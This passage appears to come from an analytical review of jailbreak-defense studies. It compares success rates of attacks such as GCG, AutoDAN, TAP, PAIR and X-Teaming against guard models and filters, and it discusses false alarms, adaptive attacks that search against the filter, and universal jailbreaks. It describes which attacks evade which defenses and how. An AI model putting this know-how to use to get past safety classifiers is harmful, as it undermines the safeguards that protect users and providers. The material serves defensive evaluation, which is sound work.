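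The table compares GCG with three fluent attacks on the same 100 harmful requests. AutoDAN is Liu and colleagues' wrapper attack, and LLM-Fuzzer uses a second language model to vary jailbreak prompts. GuardReasoner is a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The study classifies SemanticSmooth but doesn't test it.

| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
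| None | 13% | 2% | 13% | 49% |
| Perplexity filter | 10% | 2% | 14% | 48% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 3% | 14% | 50% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, reading prompts | 10% | 2% | 14% | 45% |
| Llama Guard, reading answers | 9% | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| WildGuard, reading prompts | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| WildGuard, reading answers | 5% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
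| GuardReasoner, reading answers | 4% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the GCG attacks and none of the fluent ones. The perplexity filter did little even against GCG, because Wang and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests, and 62% of the GCG prompts scored below that. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which judge content, greatly reduced the success of both GCG and the fluent attacks.

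With no defense, AutoDAN worked on only two of the 100 requests, so its results can't be used to tell good defenses from bad ones. Every defense faced the same GCG and AutoDAN prompts, but Wang and colleagues ran TAP and LLM-Fuzzer afresh for each defense, which adds noise to those two columns. TAP's rise from 13% to 17% with Prompt Guard may just be chance variation between searches.

The original Llama Guard flagged 61% of the GCG prompts, but GCG's success rate fell only from 13% to 10%. Out of every 100 prompts, it must have flagged about three of the 13 that worked and 58 of the 87 that failed anyway.

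Averaged over all nine attacks, the success rate was 23.7% with no defense and 30.3% with SmoothLLM, the worst result of any defense. Wang and colleagues suggest that altering the text works mainly against attacks with a suffix. But the whole rise comes from ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack that succeeded 22.7% of the time with no defense and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. The 89.3% could be an error, because no other defense raised ActorAttack's success rate and the table gives the same figure as SmoothLLM's pass guardrail rate. Without ActorAttack, the averages are 23.8% with no defense and 23.0% with SmoothLLM.

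A smaller rise is more believable. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the web, SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 7.8% to 11.5%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005 in a two-proportion test). This supports Pratap and colleagues' suggestion that random characters can weaken a model's refusals.

The other multi-turn attack, X-Teaming, uses a second language model to conduct the conversation and refine its messages. It succeeded 91% of the time with no defense and 64% of the time against GradientCuff, which looks for patterns in how changes to the prompt affect the model's tendency to refuse. Against every other defense, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which were very effective against TAP, made no difference to X-Teaming's success rate.

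### Attacks built from known templates

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 17 attacks and ran 16 of them against eight defenses, first one at a time and then all together. They used 160 questions that break the usage policies of major providers. The models ranged from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

The table shows average success rates. GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter need access to a model's internals, so their averages cover only the five models that Chu and colleagues ran themselves. The averages for the other attacks cover all nine. GPTFuzz is the same kind of attack as LLM-Fuzzer. The reminder is a standing instruction to behave responsibly.

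| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | AdvPrompter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 70% | 58% | 64% | 65% | 34% |
| Perplexity filter | 9% | 70% | 58% | 64% | 65% | 34% |
| Moderation API | 57% | 69% | 50% | 63% | 65% | 34% |
| Reminder | 51% | 61% | 50% | 57% | 59% | 26% |
| Erase-and-check | 46% | 1% | 30% | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Prompt Guard | 12% | 0% | 1% | 56% | 59% | 29% |
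| Llama Guard | 38% | 36% | 40% | 46% | 50% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 28% | 38% | 30% | 37% | 43% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17% | 36% | 18% | 33% | 38% | 12% |
| All eight | 2% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 19% | 4% |

The perplexity filter was much more effective against GCG than the one in the other study, but it had no measurable effect on the five readable attacks. Of those five, Prompt Guard stopped AutoDAN and GPTFuzz almost completely but barely affected PAIR, TAP and AdvPrompter.

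Chu and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts are made. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz vary handwritten jailbreaks, so their prompts resemble one another and differ from what ordinary users write. PAIR and TAP write each prompt from scratch. Two other results fit this explanation. Prompt Guard also reduced the success rate of three handwritten role-play jailbreaks to zero, and in tests by Wang and colleagues it stopped LLM-Fuzzer but not TAP, although it let through 42% of AutoDAN's prompts.

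So a defense that stops a fluent attack may have learned only a family of templates. Bassani and Sanchez found the same weakness in Granite Guardian when they reworded a template it had recognized.

Erase-and-check worked better against AutoDAN than against GCG, even though its guarantee covers short suffixes such as GCG's. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 70% to 1%, while GCG still succeeded 46% of the time. Many of the test questions concern matters such as political activities or impersonation, which a guard may not flag even in plain words, so the guarantee has little effect. AutoDAN's prompts contain the same questions, so the guard was probably flagging the role-play text around them. There is plenty of that text, since the prompts average over 300 tokens.

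Stacking all eight defenses left PAIR at 16% and TAP at 19%. If the defenses missed prompts independently, multiplying their separate effects would give about 5% for PAIR and 9% for TAP. They evidently tend to miss the same prompts, so adding more filters of these kinds helps less than it would if their misses were independent.

### Questions that the models answered anyway

Chu and colleagues also asked every question without an attack, and the average success rate was 42%. GCG's 57% and PAIR's 64% therefore include many answers that needed no attack. On the five models where AdvPrompter ran, the success rate was 34% with its suffixes and about 40% without them.

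The average combines two groups of categories with very different answer rates. In six of the 16 categories, including adult content, political activities and impersonation, the models answered between 78% and 94% of plain questions. In the other ten, which include illegal activities, hate and malicious software, they answered between 3% and 34%. I group the category averages the same way below.

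| Questions | Asked plainly | Average over the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Six categories that models mostly answer | 85% | 67% |
| The other ten categories | 15% | 46% |

The attacks tripled the success rate in the ten stricter categories but lowered it in the other six. Chu and colleagues noticed this on Llama 3.1 and concluded that strongly protected models react to the jailbreak text as well as to the question. That model answered 39% of the questions when they were asked plainly, but none of them when they were asked with one handwritten role-play prompt.

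This makes the defenses' results harder to interpret. GCG's 9% against the perplexity filter is far below the no-attack rate because the filter also blocked prompts whose questions the model would have answered without the suffix. An attacker with such a question could leave the suffix out. The 16% that PAIR kept against all eight defenses may likewise be mostly questions that guard models don't classify as harmful. Running the questions alone through the same defenses would settle this, but the comparison covers only attacks.

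A strongly protected target causes the reverse problem, as with AutoDAN's 2% success rate on Llama-3-8B. A fair test needs a target that refuses most plain requests but complies under the attack.

### Confused replies

Defenses that alter the prompt produce some replies that neither refuse nor help. Suppose an attack gets 50 harmful answers and 50 refusals from 100 requests. After a defense scrambles the text, the model gives 10 harmful answers, 40 refusals and 50 confused replies in which it asks what the user means or discusses something else. If every reply without a refusal keyword counts as a jailbreak, the attack's measured success rate rises from 50% to 60%, whereas it falls to 10% if a judge looks for harmful content.

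The results for SmoothLLM show gaps of similar size. With DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, 66% of the prompts got past SmoothLLM's vote, but only 15% led to an answer with the top harm score. With harmful requests in Bengali, the figures were 57.5% and 3.2%. If the vote used a keyword list, as in SmoothLLM's original GCG tests, many of the answers that passed were probably confused or useless.

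The stricter judge still misses answers that give an attacker partial help, because it counts only replies with the top score. It also counts every garbled reply as a success for the defense, although the same garbling would spoil replies to harmless prompts. Counting garbled replies separately, for both harmful and harmless requests, would show how much of a defense's success comes from damaging the model's replies.

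### Detection rates and false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, as tests of Prompt Guard show. Xin and colleagues found that it flagged 94 to 100% of TAP's prompts, but their version also flagged every harmless request. The version Wang and colleagues tested flagged 6% of TAP's prompts and few harmless requests. Different settings probably explain most of the gap.

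The false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. Wang and colleagues used ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look toxic. The highest rate for any defense was 8.3% on AlpacaEval and 22.1% on OR-Bench. The 22.1% rate came from a version of SelfDefend, which has another language model check the prompt while the target model works on its answer.

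For the other defenses, a chart in the study gives only scaled scores, from 0 for the most false alarms to 1 for the fewest. The scores still put a floor under each rate on OR-Bench:

| Defense | Harmless prompts flagged, at least |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, reading prompts | 12% |
| SmoothLLM | 11% |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 10% |
| Llama Guard, reading prompts | 5% |
| Prompt Guard | 2% |
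| WildGuard, reading answers | 2% |
| GuardReasoner, reading answers | 2% |
| Llama Guard, reading answers | 1% |

These floors are close to the true rates if the best defense, the perplexity filter, flagged almost nothing. The two guard models that did best against TAP when reading prompts raised about five times as many false alarms on prompts as on answers. A harmless question can sound alarming even though its answer usually doesn't. When the models read answers instead of prompts, TAP's success rate rose from 3% to 5 or 6%.

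Wang and colleagues also combine ASR, pass guardrail rate, delay, memory and false positives into one score. Prompt Guard comes first, although it did nothing against TAP. GuardReasoner, when it reads prompts, has the lowest average ASR but comes last, below the perplexity filter, which lets through 96% of attacks. Delay, memory and false positives are three of the five measures, so a defense that does well on them can outrank one that stops far more attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that no defense does best on every measure.

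Because attacks are rare, most of a guard model's flags can be false alarms even when its false positive rate is low. In the test by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Half of the requests were harmful, so 94% of its flags were correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, Llama Guard would correctly flag 96 out of 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 6,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Everyday harmless prompts should trigger fewer false alarms than the deliberately difficult ones in the test, but even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about five to one.

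The false alarms span many topics, so a provider could not prevent them all by exempting one. Xin and colleagues found them in all ten of their categories, from physical harm (14.3% of false alarms) to disinformation (5.9%), and traced many of the errors to words such as "bomb" in historical or medical questions.

### When the filter's verdict enters the search

Most of these figures come from prompts that an attacker prepared without considering the defense. Xin and colleagues ran a small test in which the attacker did consider it, using TAP against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's moderation API as the filter.

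TAP tries prompts in batches and has GPT-4 score the answers. The standard version stops once an answer gets the top score, even if the filter would block it. The adaptive version continues until a top-scoring answer also passes the filter.

| | Standard TAP | Adaptive TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the filter in place | 28.4% | 88.3% |
| Average iterations, all requests | 2.03 | 3.42 |
| Average iterations, successful requests | 1.83 | 2.52 |

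TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter. The filter lowered that rate by 69 percentage points in the standard test but by nine in the adaptive test, so almost seven-eighths of the apparent protection disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account.

Xin and colleagues emphasize that even the adaptive attack succeeded less often than attacks on an unfiltered model, and that it needed 68% more iterations. They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking.

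Both readings are correct, and the number of iterations per success makes them easier to compare. If the search with no filter takes the same 2.03 iterations as the standard one, each success takes about 2.1 iterations without a filter and 3.9 when the attacker adapts to one, so the filter nearly doubles the attacker's work. The standard attacker, who ignores the filter, needs still more, about 7.1 iterations per success.

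How much a 68% increase matters depends on how long the attack took to begin with. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, TAP took an average of 772 minutes for 160 questions, or just under five minutes each. A 68% increase would bring that to about eight minutes each.

The test favored the attacker because Mistral-7B rarely refuses, which left the search little to overcome except the filter, and because the moderation API misses many harmful answers. Wang and colleagues also ran their searches with each defense in place, but on a model that resists TAP fairly well. With WildGuard screening prompts for that model, TAP succeeded 3% of the time and LLM-Fuzzer 0%. A prompt vague enough to pass a good guard may no longer get a harmful answer from a model that tends to refuse. However, X-Teaming succeeded 96% of the time against the same guard and model.

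Results for the other defenses vary just as widely. On Vicuna, adaptive searches removed most of erase-and-check's protection against AutoDAN but only a little of SmoothLLM's already weaker protection against PAIR. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the strongest known attack gets past the company's deployed classifiers almost every time.

### What repeated probing costs

Defenders can argue that adaptive tests overstate the danger. A test lets an attacker search until the budget runs out, whereas a provider can limit queries, close accounts that trigger too many flags, and retrain its defenses on the attacks it sees. Human testers who had permission to keep attacking Anthropic's production system found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries.

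Experiments by Chu and colleagues give some support to query limits. An attacker who can't search against the real target has to search against another model and send the target only the finished prompts. The researchers tested this by writing prompts against Vicuna-7B and sending them to the eight other models, with no added defense.

| Attack | Searched on the target itself | Written for Vicuna, then sent |
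|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 63% | 40% |
| TAP | 64% | 54% |

The same eight models answered about 40% of the questions when asked plainly. Without access to the target, PAIR lost its entire advantage over asking plainly, and TAP lost about two-fifths of its advantage. Vicuna, the stand-in for the target, is old and weakly protected, so a better stand-in might produce prompts that transfer better.

Bans depend on a low false positive rate. Suppose a provider closes an account after five flags, and a harmless user sends 1,000 prompts. Anthropic's production system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. If the provider wrongly flags prompts at that rate, the user has less than one chance in 5,000 of losing the account. At 5%, the user can expect 50 flags and will almost certainly lose it. This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but they aren't for a chemist or security researcher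 whose daily questions resemble dangerous ones. Such a user could reach the limit even under a very accurate system.

Retraining works better against some attacks than others. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. When OpenAI moved to a new version in February, the handwritten jailbreaks and most of the attacks that rely on encoding or translation became largely ineffective. The success rates of PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz stayed relatively stable through the updates. The February update changed the model rather than a guard in front of it, but retraining a guard is likely to meet a similar difficulty, because an attack that writes new prompts can start again after the guard has been trained on the old ones.

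The cost argument also holds only if the attacker has to probe the provider's system. If the guard is a public model, an attacker can run it privately, and the provider sees none of the failed attempts. Several of the strongest guards in these comparisons, including WildGuard, are openly available.

TAP has to search again for every new request, so a filter that doubles the work doubles it each time. A universal jailbreak needs only one search, and many people can use what one person found. The one that took 100 hours to find against Anthropic's exchange classifier would average six minutes of work per person if 1,000 people used it before the provider noticed. For universal jailbreaks, how quickly the provider detects and blocks the attack matters more than how long it took to find.
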